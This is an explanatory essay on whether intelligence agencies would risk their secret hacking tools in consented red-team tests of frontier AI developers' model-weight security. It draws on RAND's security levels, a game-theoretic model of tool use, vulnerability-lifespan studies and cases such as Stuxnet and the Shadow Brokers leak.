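# Would government testers use their best secret capabilities against an AI developer?

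## What would a state-grade test of an AI developer involve?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Their model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, are among their most valuable assets, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Several proposals would therefore have government hackers and intelligence officers attack these companies, with the companies' consent, to see whether they can steal the weights. A red team is a group that has permission to attack an organisation in order to test its defences. A state-grade test would use a red team with the skills, tools and patience of a leading intelligence service.

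Intelligence services depend on keeping their tools secret. A software flaw that only one agency knows about gives it access to foreign networks until someone else notices the flaw, and each use risks exposing it. An agency that tests a friendly company with its best tools may therefore lose them, but without them the test is weaker than the attack people are worried about.

### Why states would want the weights

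The standard account is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for it, including six government specialists in information security. Its argument is mostly about cost. Weights are the product of the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that make a frontier model hard to build. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense, but needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at 2024 prices. He also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly when RAND wrote.

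The stakes for a government may be higher than the price of a training run. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a non-profit task force, mainly concerns a company close to automating AI research. Such a company would use its model to build the next one, so a rival state would have strong reasons to take the model or to stop somebody else from having it.

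### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes by the resources behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research ideas rather than weights, repeats the definitions unchanged. The figures are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
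|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate; also an insider |
| OC4 | 100, across several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state group on a standard operation |
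| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Most capable state on a top-priority operation |

OC3 is an odd mixture because it includes disgruntled senior researchers, who have little money but a working badge. The gap between the top two classes, OC4 and OC5, matters more here. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. An OC5 team also has advantages that don't show up in its budget, such as access the state has built up over decades, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

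Each class has a matching security level. A company at SL1 can likely thwart OC1 attacks, and so on up to SL4. RAND's wording is weaker for SL5, where the system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. The SL5 benchmark includes eight independent layers of security, against four at SL4 and two at SL3, and it keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except where production use requires otherwise. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that getting there would likely take help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more optimistic about inference, which means running a finished model. Proven technology would suffice to build such centres now, if their users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical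 access. But a company also has to train models and let researchers work on them.

RAND defines SL5 by a result, the defeat of most OC5 operations, but describes it through a list of measures. A company could adopt every measure and still lose its weights, so adopting them doesn't prove that it has reached SL5. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed badly about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. There is little public evidence to settle the disagreement, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The people best placed to settle it work for the agencies that carry out such attacks, which is the best reason for asking those agencies to try to steal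 the weights.

### Nevo's live-fire exercises

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's weights report, explicitly calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and security operations. He doubts that companies will pay for enough security on their own. A backdoor that a foreign power plants for use in wartime costs the company nothing in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind competitors that don't.

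As the red-team part of this programme, the government would conduct a "live-fire" exercise against strategically important AI systems every quarter. Three bodies would lead it: the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks; US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks; and the CIA, which recruits human sources abroad. They would use zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and that have no fix) and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). They would also break into buildings and trick staff into giving them access (social engineering). Some tests would start with an insider's credentials, to find out how far a rogue employee could get. Nevo wants techniques that commercial penetration testing "cannot replicate", and would require companies to fix critical findings quickly.

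He does not say how the agencies would protect those tools. This is a little surprising, because he acknowledges elsewhere in the essay that "sensitivities" have kept the government from sharing some of its anti-tamper technology, which protects equipment against physical interference. The government is probably at least as reluctant to share its attack tools.

The duty to fix findings makes the problem worse. If the NSA gets in through a zero-day in a common operating system, that is a critical finding the company has to act on. A proper repair requires telling the operating system's maker, whose patch then goes to every customer, including any foreign target the NSA was using the same flaw against. The company could instead put another barrier around the weak component without learning exactly what was wrong, but its engineers would then be working with incomplete information.

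Nevo also leaves open how big an exercise would be. If the team starts afresh each quarter, it gets about as much time as RAND allows a criminal syndicate, and far less than the years of an OC5 operation. The agencies could instead run one long campaign and report every three months. But if they do start afresh each quarter, the tools and access they bring on the first day make the test state-grade, rather than its time or money, and those are what they'd least like to put at risk.

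### Which attacks depend on a secret

RAND lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Many need no secret capabilities. Attackers can exploit flaws the company hasn't patched, crack weak passwords, or look for a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. A commercial team can try any of these without using up a secret capability. Sorting the rest by what the agency would have to hide is more useful than using RAND's categories, and gives four groups: secret exploits, hardware implants, close access and human recruitment.

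Secret exploits include individual zero-days, a supply of them (what RAND calls "direct access to zero-days at scale"), and undisclosed weaknesses in login systems, encryption and machine-learning software. RAND points out that a flaw in widely used software is worth much more than a flaw in one company's system because it works against many targets, and that using it carries some risk of making it useless against all of them.

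A hardware implant is a component or firmware change secretly added to equipment to give an attacker access. RAND classes implants in equipment a company buys as supply chain attacks, and devices an intruder leaves behind as physical access. Simple implants can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. But the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought tampering with the supply chain was much harder for weak attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence.

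Close-access operations need people or devices physically near the target. An officer might slip past the building's access controls, get at an employee's laptop somewhere else, or tap a line. Side-channel attacks often belong here as well. In these the attacker recovers data from something a machine gives off unintentionally, such as electromagnetic emissions, and RAND's experts differed widely on how feasible they are. (RAND also lists armed break-in and military takeover. Those depend on force more than on secrecy, and they hardly belong in a friendly exercise.)

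Human recruitment covers bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add seduction and elicitation (drawing information out of people in conversation). Participants in their workshop consistently treated human intelligence as the most serious threat, but they were discussing research ideas, which employees can remember. The ranking may not apply to model weights, because no one can memorise terabytes of data, though a recruited employee could still help an attacker get access to them.

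Real operations combine these methods. A recruited technician might plug in an implant that delivers an exploit. If the agency leaves one of the three out of the test, the attack may fail at that step, and the company's defences will look better than they are.

Intelligence services use the phrase "sources and methods" for all four groups. It means the people, tools and techniques that a service uses to obtain information and keeps secret so that they go on working. The recruited employee is a source, and the exploit, the implant and the way into the building are methods. Once the target learns of them, it can patch the software, inspect the hardware, change the locks or dismiss the employee. To burn a capability is to lose it because its use or disclosure lets others detect, fix or copy it.

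An agency can try several ways of running the exercise without compromising its secret capabilities. It can confine knowledge of a secret to a compartment, a restricted group of named people. It can practise adversary emulation, copying the known tools and behaviour of a particular foreign attacker instead of using its own. It can attack a replica, a copy of the company's equipment or software that is separate from the live system. Or the referees can issue a white card, a ruling that the red team has achieved a step it did not carry out. European financial regulators call this kind of help a leg-up in their tests. The last three methods no longer show directly whether the agency could have taken the weights.

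### Testing a model is not attacking its developer

American agencies already evaluate what someone could do with a frontier model, for instance whether it can find and exploit software flaws. Testing the developer's security is a separate task, in which testers attack the company to see whether someone could steal the model. A model could pass every evaluation even if its weights were stored on a badly defended server.

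The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of the evaluation work. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models before launch* (Gold, 2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, give CAISI early access, that developers supply versions with reduced safeguards, and that the newer agreements allow testing in classified environments.

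In June 2026, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the NSA a leading part in assessing AI models. The NSA and other agencies are to develop classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside check. The complaint is fair, but it concerns how models are measured.

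The order's statement of policy mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate patches, which should help AI companies and others who run the software. It has no provision for the NSA to attack a developer's own defences.

Little is public about how the scheme works in practice. Semafor reported that by early August the White House had discussed its framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". He did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026) or whether the voluntary arrangement was fully running (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026). ExecutiveGov mentions testing the security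 of classified networks as one use of such access, but this tests the government's own systems, not the AI company's.

These accounts concern access to models. An agency and a company could secretly agree on an attack, so the lack of an announcement would be weak evidence that none had taken place. The NSA's willingness to evaluate models is also weak evidence about whether it would attack a developer with its best tools. For an evaluation, the NSA can keep its benchmarks on machines it controls and have the developer bring the model to them. In an attack, the NSA's exploits and implants would have to run on the developer's equipment, where monitoring software may record them and the developer's engineers may study them.

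## What does an agency lose by using a secret capability?

An exploit that runs on a developer's equipment leaves traces, which can lead to the agency losing the exploit. This loss happens in four steps, of which the first may take seconds and the rest may take years.

First, an attack leaves traces on the machines it touches. The operating system may write a crash report, a server may log a process it has never run before, or a monitor may keep a copy of the network traffic. A careful intruder deletes the records he can reach, but a well-run company immediately copies its logs to a separate system.

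Second, an analyst finds the trace, which often takes a long time. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite an average of 312 days for attacks that use a zero-day. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, escaped detection for 17 months.

Third, the analyst uses the trace to find the code, and the code to find the flaw, then reports the flaw to the software's maker. The maker sends every customer a patch, and anyone who compares the old version with the new one can work out where the flaw was.

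Fourth, security firms and other governments can search years of old logs for the same trace. The analyst can describe it precisely, for example by the fingerprint of a file, the address of a server or an unusual sequence of instructions. A patch only stops future attacks, but this search can expose unnoticed operations that ended long ago, which may well be the worse loss for an intelligence service.

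An exposed exploit can keep working against machines that haven't been patched. Axelrod and Iliev mention a study in which about 30% of published flaws were still unpatched after a month. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of secret exploits, describes "immortal" flaws in products whose makers no longer issue updates. But an agency can usually get into neglected machines with flaws that are already public. It needs zero-days for targets that patch promptly, and those are the targets it loses first when an exploit is exposed.

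### Why the loss spreads

An operation uses an exploit to break into a machine, a software implant that stays there and carries out commands, and servers that send those commands. Exploits and implants are expensive to write, so an agency has good reason to reuse them, along with the servers. If a developer's logs contain the address of one of these servers, defenders can look for every other machine that has contacted it. An agency that uses a new exploit to deliver an old implant therefore puts at risk every operation that relies on that implant. It could write a new implant and rent new servers just for the test, but that would take more time and money.

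An agency can also lose several exploits at once even if they share no code. Ablon and Bogart warn that when somebody discloses one flaw, other researchers often find similar ones. They suggest that the owner of a secret flaw work out a "cut-off radius" around it and disclose nothing inside that radius. People who sell exploits will generally sell similar ones to different customers only if they are reasonably sure that the discovery of one won't lead to the other. A single attack can also expose several exploits. Stuxnet carried four zero-days, so anyone who took the worm apart could learn about all four.

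### Use it now or keep it?

An agency with a secret tool has to weigh what it would gain today against what it might gain later. Axelrod and Iliev turned this into a small mathematical model. The tool can be an exploit, but it can also be an insider or a trick played on staff. (Axelrod had built an earlier version in the 1970s to study the timing of surprise, and the two compare the problem to deciding when to use a double agent.)

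Each year the agency sees the current stakes, *s*, meaning what it would gain by using the tool now. It knows how often high and low stakes come up, but not when the next high ones will. Four other quantities matter:

- *S*, stealth, is the chance that the tool still works next year if the agency uses it now.
- *P*, persistence, is the chance that it still works next year if the agency leaves it alone.
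- *w*, the discount, is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today.
- *V* is the value of owning a working tool, before the agency knows this year's stakes.

If the agency uses the tool, it gets the stakes now and has a chance *S* of still owning the tool next year. That is worth *s* + *wSV*. If it waits, it gets nothing now and keeps the tool with chance *P*, which is worth *wPV*. It should use the tool when

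*s* + *wSV* > *wPV*, or in other words when *s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The right-hand side is the threshold, *T*. The difference *P* − *S* is the extra risk from using the tool, and multiplying it by *wV* gives the expected loss. The agency should use the tool only when the stakes exceed that loss.

China's restriction of rare-earth exports in 2010, one of Axelrod and Iliev's examples, shows why the two probabilities have to be kept separate. China supplied 97% of the world's exports, and importers were content with the cheap supply, so its power to cut them off could have lasted for years (high *P*). It then cut off Japan during a dispute over a fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others began investing in production elsewhere, and the same threat wouldn't work again (low *S*). Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for something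 more important than the captain's release.

### A worked example

Suppose the stakes in any year are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most valuable operation the agency can ever expect. Then the stakes exceed *T* with probability 1 − *T*, and when they do, they average (1 + *T*)/2. The value of the tool is

*V* = (1 − *T*) × [(1 + *T*)/2 + *wSV*] + *T* × *wPV*.

Since *T* equals *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, this simplifies to *V*(1 − *wS*) = (1 + *T*²)/2, which is a quadratic equation in *V*.

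Suppose *w* = 0.95 and the tool has an even chance of surviving each use (*S* = 0.5) and a 95% chance of lasting the year unused (*P* = 0.95). Then *V* is about 1.21 and *T* about 0.52. If a developer asks for a test worth 0.2 to the agency, a fifth as much as its best possible operation, the agency should refuse, because the test is worth less than half of what it puts at risk.

The same test becomes worth doing if other people are likely to find the flaw soon anyway. With *P* = 0.6, for example, *V* falls to about 0.96 and *T* to about 0.09. The test is worth doing when *P* is below about 0.71, because waiting would then save the agency too little.

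Assuming that stakes are evenly spread probably overstates the agency's willingness to use its tool. In international affairs a few events matter far more than the rest, and Axelrod and Iliev show that this raises the threshold for using the tool, which they illustrate with dice. Suppose an ordinary die sets the stakes, from 1 to 6, and *w*, *S* and *P* are the same as in the first case above. The agency should then use its tool on half of all rolls. If the faces instead read 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, it should use the tool only on a 16 or a 32. A routine test of a friendly company is unlikely to have stakes that high.

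### How long do secret flaws last?

The example depends on *P*, and for software flaws we have some evidence about it. Ablon and Bogart got rare access to the records of a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. The records covered just over 200 exploits between 2002 and 2016. For the 127 whose lifetimes they could analyse, they estimated that an average of 6.9 years passed between the group finding a flaw and somebody else finding and disclosing it. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock.

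In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris got higher numbers with a different method. They collected 2,679 serious flaws reported to the makers of four open-source products and counted how many had a second, independent finder. Overall, 12.7% did. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. It was only 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, but that sample was small, with two flaws out of 57.

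The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws in one private stock became publicly known, whereas Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw. The flaws also differed. The private group chose its flaws for use in operations, and about 60% of them were in closed-source products, mainly Microsoft's. Bug hunters who report to the same company may use the same search tools on the same code, and their reports cover a wider range of flaws than a stock chosen for attack.

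Ablon and Bogart's question fits an intelligence agency's situation more closely, but their dataset is small and secret, so nobody can check it. Herr and colleagues published their dataset and had to correct it within months, because they had counted some duplicates that Google's own testing software generated. The correction lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. The dataset also misses later finders, because few people bother to report a flaw once a patch is out, and this pushes the rates down. Herr and colleagues decline to apply their rates to the flaws an intelligence agency holds, since no public research shows what those flaws are like.

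The table shows what each rate would imply if it were the yearly chance of losing an unused tool, with the other assumptions of the worked example unchanged. The third row assumes that the risk is the same every year, as Ablon and Bogart did when they estimated the mean life.

| Measurement | Lost in a year | *P* | Threshold *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private stock, typical yearly rediscovery | 5.76% | 0.94 | 0.50 |
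| Chrome, flaws with a second finder | 10.8% | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Private stock, from the mean life of 6.9 years | 13.5% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Android, flaws with a second finder | 21.9% | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The rates in the first and third rows come from the same exploits but differ by a factor of more than two. The lower rate is a median over yearly windows that varied widely, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the agency refuses a test worth 0.2 in every row, so the difference between the two studies doesn't affect this decision, though it matters a lot in the debate about whether governments should disclose flaws.

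Some people in the trade think exploits last a much shorter time. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes one of them, named Brown, who had seen an average shelf life closer to one year, with a maximum of three. If he is right, *P* is only about 0.37. Even if using a tool halves its chance of survival, the threshold is then about 0.11 and the agency should agree to the test. Ablon and Bogart's data support him slightly. The private group had bought five exploits from outside sellers, and those lasted only 1.4 years on average. That is a small sample, but an agency choosing an exploit to risk in a test might start with those it has bought.

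An agency would have trouble predicting which of the tools it made itself would last longest. Ablon and Bogart compared flaws by type, by platform and by whether the source code was open. None of these reliably predicted a long or short life, though with so few deaths they could have missed a real difference. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, did find differences between products. Flaws in business server software, which an AI developer runs plenty of, had lasted about three years on average, longer than those in most other categories. However, Tierney and colleagues rarely knew when a flaw had first appeared, so they counted from the last major release before its discovery, a rough substitute.

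### What if AI finds the flaws faster?

All of these figures come from a time when people did most of the searching. AI systems now look for flaws as well, and the clearinghouse set up by the June 2026 executive order is meant to get more of them found and patched. Axelrod and Iliev considered the effect of more searching when they discussed the growing market for zero-days. It lowers *P*, because somebody else is more likely to find any given flaw. That lowers the threshold, so owners have less reason to hoard their tools and use them sooner. It also lowers the price of a tool.

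The threshold depends on the gap between *P* and *S*. AI can also read logs, and if that helps defenders spot an intrusion and trace it back to the flaw, *S* falls too. Suppose *P* drops to 0.6, as in the second case above, but *S* drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The threshold is then about 0.28 instead of 0.09, and the agency goes back to refusing the test. It is hard to guess which effect will be larger, but a frontier AI developer is probably among the first places where *S* will fall.

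### What the model leaves out

A single value of *S* is too crude for a decision about one test because, as Axelrod and Iliev point out, stealth depends on the target's vigilance. An agency therefore risks more by using a tool against a developer with excellent monitoring than against a careless ministry. But this developer has agreed to the attack and could also agree to protect the tool. If the test is a one-off, the agency can set *S* to the tool's chance of surviving that test and leave *V* at 1.21. With *P* at 0.95, a test worth 0.2 then justifies using the tool if it has at least a 78% chance of surviving. If that chance is 90%, a test worth about 0.06 is enough. So even for long-lived tools, the case for refusing depends on how well the company can keep the tool secret.

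*V* also has to include the value of every other operation that relies on the same flaw. A flaw in a common operating system may support dozens of operations, and the agency could lose them all in the same week. If only one American developer uses a program, the agency can exploit a flaw in it without putting other operations at risk.

In the model, a lost tool is also gone for good, but a real agency can replace it. In Ablon and Bogart's data, the median time to turn a known flaw into a working exploit was 22 days, although finding the flaw usually takes longer. They conclude that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Tierney and colleagues estimate that the Marine Corps would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, or roughly $5 million to $15 million a year for each weapon. That isn't much compared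 with the value of a frontier model's weights. Replacement costs alone should therefore leave agencies quite willing to use their exploits, but money can't restore access to a foreign network that took years to establish, or hide an old operation once somebody has found it.

Keeping a flaw secret also carries the risk that rivals may already have it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that Ablon and Bogart counted flaws that became public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about foreign services that find the same flaws and don't disclose them. An undisclosed discovery leaves the agency's tool working, so it hardly changes *P*. But it leaves the AI developer exposed to a flaw its own government knows about, and *V* doesn't include that harm.

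Finally, exposure can reveal who used the tool. Axelrod and Iliev accept that losses from an operation include political ones, and they think Stuxnet's planners may have given too little weight to the precedent they would set if the worm escaped. The victim of a secret operation who finds an implant usually has to guess where it came from, but a company that has invited the NSA to attack it knows who attacked and roughly when. Its engineers can attribute any otherwise unexplained trace from those weeks to the agency. If the same trace turns up in a foreign ministry's logs from five years earlier, anyone who has seen both sets of records knows who broke into the ministry. This can happen even with a tool that no longer works on anything important, for which *V* is zero and the agency should go ahead under the formula.

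## How were earlier state toolkits exposed?

Intelligence services have had their secret tools exposed several times, including in five well-documented cases between 2010 and 2017. Outside analysts found Stuxnet, Regin and the Equation Group's tools on computers that had been attacked with them. The Shadow Brokers, a group of unknown identity, published NSA tools, and a CIA engineer gave WikiLeaks the files known as Vault 7.

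Governments rarely admit they own such toolkits, so the evidence linking each one to a state varies. A link is confirmed if the government or a court has acknowledged it, reported if insiders have described it to journalists, and inferred if analysts have worked it out from the code or the choice of victims.

### Stuxnet (2010)

Stuxnet sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It looked for Windows computers with the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, and used those computers to change the controllers' code. The centrifuges then ran at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

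The network at Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet copied itself from machine to machine and onto USB sticks, which is also how it escaped. Each copy carried a list of the computers it had passed through. In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security firm Symantec used these lists to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. From there it spread to those organisations' partners and then to other computers. By late September 2010 it was on about 100,000 computers, some 40% of them outside Iran. A single infection in March 2010 may have caused most of the spread, since the variant released that month accounts for 69% of the infections Symantec could trace.

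Sergey Ulasen, a Belarusian malware analyst, identified the Stuxnet worm in June 2010, according to Gupta's *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare, and why it still matters*. Its owners then lost one part after another. Within five weeks of the first report, Verisign had revoked the two stolen certificates that made Stuxnet's drivers look legitimate, and Symantec was watching the traffic to its command servers. Microsoft patched the first of the four Windows flaws it exploited within seven weeks and another after three months. But Symantec thought the attackers had probably finished their initial attack by then.

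Two of those four flaws weren't entirely secret. Unrelated malware had used one in November 2008, and a security magazine had printed details of another in April 2009. Microsoft fixed neither until after Stuxnet was discovered. The rediscovery rates that Ablon and Bogart measured may therefore overstate how fast an agency loses its tools, because a flaw can remain usable after it becomes public.

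An older version stayed hidden for longer. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, dates its command servers to November 2005, and somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. That was 31 months before Ulasen's firm reported the later worm, which Axelrod and Iliev say went undetected for 17 months. Nobody recognised the older file until analysts had learned from later versions what to look for. It used none of the Windows flaws and spread only inside the Siemens software's project files. McDonald and colleagues suspect that the owners switched to more aggressive versions because this one hadn't fully achieved their goals. An agency testing an AI developer would face a similar choice, since a quieter tool is safer to use but may never reach the weights.

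Two published accounts differ on who got the worm into Natanz. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the plant by posing as a mechanic. The Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant later named a different man, the Dutch engineer Erik van Sabben, and claimed that he installed a water pump with Stuxnet on it, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*. Ralph Langner, who had analysed the worm in depth, objected that a water pump can't carry a copy. Earlier reports had mentioned a USB stick. It isn't clear that Van Sabben knew what he was delivering.

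A method can be exposed without exposing the source who helped to use it. Whoever the source was, the first of these two accounts appeared nine years after the code was discovered. Symantec could tell from the code which computers it had infected first, but could only guess that a contractor or an insider had brought it there.

The link to the United States and Israel is reported and widely believed, but WTOP's *America 250* (2026) notes that no government has openly claimed the attack.

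### Regin (2014)

Regin was a modular tool for long-term spying that its operators could adapt to each target. SecurityWeek, citing Symantec, reported that a customer sent the company a suspicious file to analyse in December 2013. Symantec published its findings in November 2014. Regin had been in use since at least 2008. Its operators withdrew it in 2011 and a new version appeared in 2013, according to AFP's *Stealthy spy software snooping for years* (2014). Nearly half of the infections Symantec found were at small businesses or on private individuals' machines.

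Symantec inferred from the quality of the Regin malware that a state was behind it, but didn't say which. The Intercept reported in the same month that Regin was the malware found at Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company, and linked it to British and American intelligence.

Symantec published traces of the toolkit, which exposed it on every network where an administrator checked for them. But the owner may have kept much of the toolkit secret, since Symantec's *Regin* says that many components probably remained undiscovered. Each victim of a modular tool can expose only the modules that the operators sent to it. In a test of an AI developer, an agency could likewise limit exposure by bringing only the modules it needed.

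### The Equation Group (2015)

Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, detected a family of implants in more than 30 countries and named their owner the Equation Group. The targets included governments, banks, telecoms companies, nuclear researchers and journalists. Kaspersky (2015) recovered two modules that could reprogram a hard drive's firmware, the built-in software that runs the drive. An implant there survives wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system. Other code used USB sticks to map networks that had no internet connection.

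VandenBrink pointed out on the SANS Institute's security site that some of this malware dated back to 2001, so the group had been at work for about 14 years. He also noted that defenders could easily check their logs against the server names listed in Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015). The report also showed every other intelligence service that somebody had made firmware implants work.

Kaspersky inferred a link between the group and Stuxnet but didn't name the NSA. The Next Web reported that a former NSA employee told Reuters the agency had developed the hard-drive technique, and that the agency declined to comment.

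### The Shadow Brokers (2016–2017)

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of the Equation Group's "cyberweapons". The auction was probably a hoax, because a few months later the group published many of the tools for free. According to *Hakerzy widma. Zagadka cyberbezpieczeństwa, której nikt nie rozwiązał*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, some of the tools had the same names as programs in the NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013.

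The most damaging tool exposed was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows and let an attacker move quickly through a network. The NSA had used it for more than five years. Former employees told the Washington Post, in a story the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The evidence that the tool came from the NSA is therefore press reporting, though it draws on several people's accounts.

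Other attackers began using EternalBlue within months. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, used it to spread to about 200,000 computers in 150 countries in less than a day. British hospitals had to cancel operations. Dagens PS's *Shadow Brokers*, a Swedish account of the leak ten years on, blames North Korea for WannaCry and puts the cost at up to $4 billion. The following month NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and wiped 45,000 computers at the shipping company Maersk. Hospitals and shippers suffered more of the harm than the NSA, which lost the tool. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles.

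Ten years later, nobody has been charged, and it is still unknown how the group got the tools. Some former NSA employees suspect a colleague. The Week's *How the NSA got hacked* reports Snowden's guess that a foreign state, probably Russia, had hijacked a machine the NSA used to manage its implants. In Reuters' account, summarised by Security Affairs, an employee or contractor had carelessly left the tools on a remote server during an operation about three years earlier. According to that account, the NSA knew about the mistake and didn't warn the companies whose products were at risk.

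### Vault 7 (2017)

Vault 7 is the only one of the five with a confirmed owner and a confirmed culprit. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, abused his administrator privileges and sent the agency's hacking files to WikiLeaks in 2016, according to Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years for largest breach* (2024). The files, which WikiLeaks began to publish in 2017, described how the CIA broke into Apple and Android phones abroad and tried to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices. They also included what appeared to be orders to spy on the 2012 French presidential election, so they covered activity from at least five years before publication.

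A court in New York sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison in 2024, mostly for the leak and partly for possessing child sexual abuse images. The judge said that the full extent of the damage would probably never be known, but that he had "no doubt it was massive" (Fortune, 2024). The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison* calls the leak the largest data breach in the CIA's history.

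### Three routes to exposure

Toolkits are exposed when someone finds them on a target, when they leak from their owner, or when shared code connects one operation to another. The five cases are examples of the first two. Duqu and fast16, two smaller discoveries that grew out of those cases, are examples of the third.

| Toolkit | Route | Earliest known activity | Became public | Link to a state |
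|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Found on targets | 2005 | 2010 | Reported: US and Israel |
| Regin | Found on targets | 2008 | 2014 | Reported: Britain and US |
| Equation Group | Found on targets | 2001 | 2015 | Reported: US |
| Shadow Brokers' files | Theft or leak | About 2012 (EternalBlue) | 2016–2017 | Reported: US |
| Vault 7 | Leak | 2012 | 2017 | Confirmed: US |
| Duqu | Reused code | 2011 | 2011 | Inferred: Stuxnet's owners |
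| fast16 | Named in another leak | 2005 | 2026 | Inferred: US |

Duqu was a spying tool that a laboratory in Budapest reported to Symantec in October 2011. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere compared it with Stuxnet, an earlier worm, and found the two nearly identical. They concluded that whoever wrote Duqu had either written Stuxnet or had access to its source code.

A leak in 2016–2017 helped to expose the sabotage tool fast16 in 2026, 21 years after somebody used it. The tool corrupted high-precision engineering calculations so that scientists would get slightly wrong results. Its name appeared in the files that the Shadow Brokers leaked, in an instruction telling NSA operators who came across it that there was "Nothing to see here – carry on". Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne later found the tool itself while looking for early Windows malware written in a particular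 programming language, and they connected it to that line (SentinelOne's *fast16*). They think the United States may have built it. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* adds that the programs it may have targeted include one that Iran has reportedly used in nuclear weapons work.

An agency can't use the dates in the table to estimate how likely its own tools are to stay secret, because the table covers only toolkits that somebody found and leaves out any that have stayed hidden since 2001.

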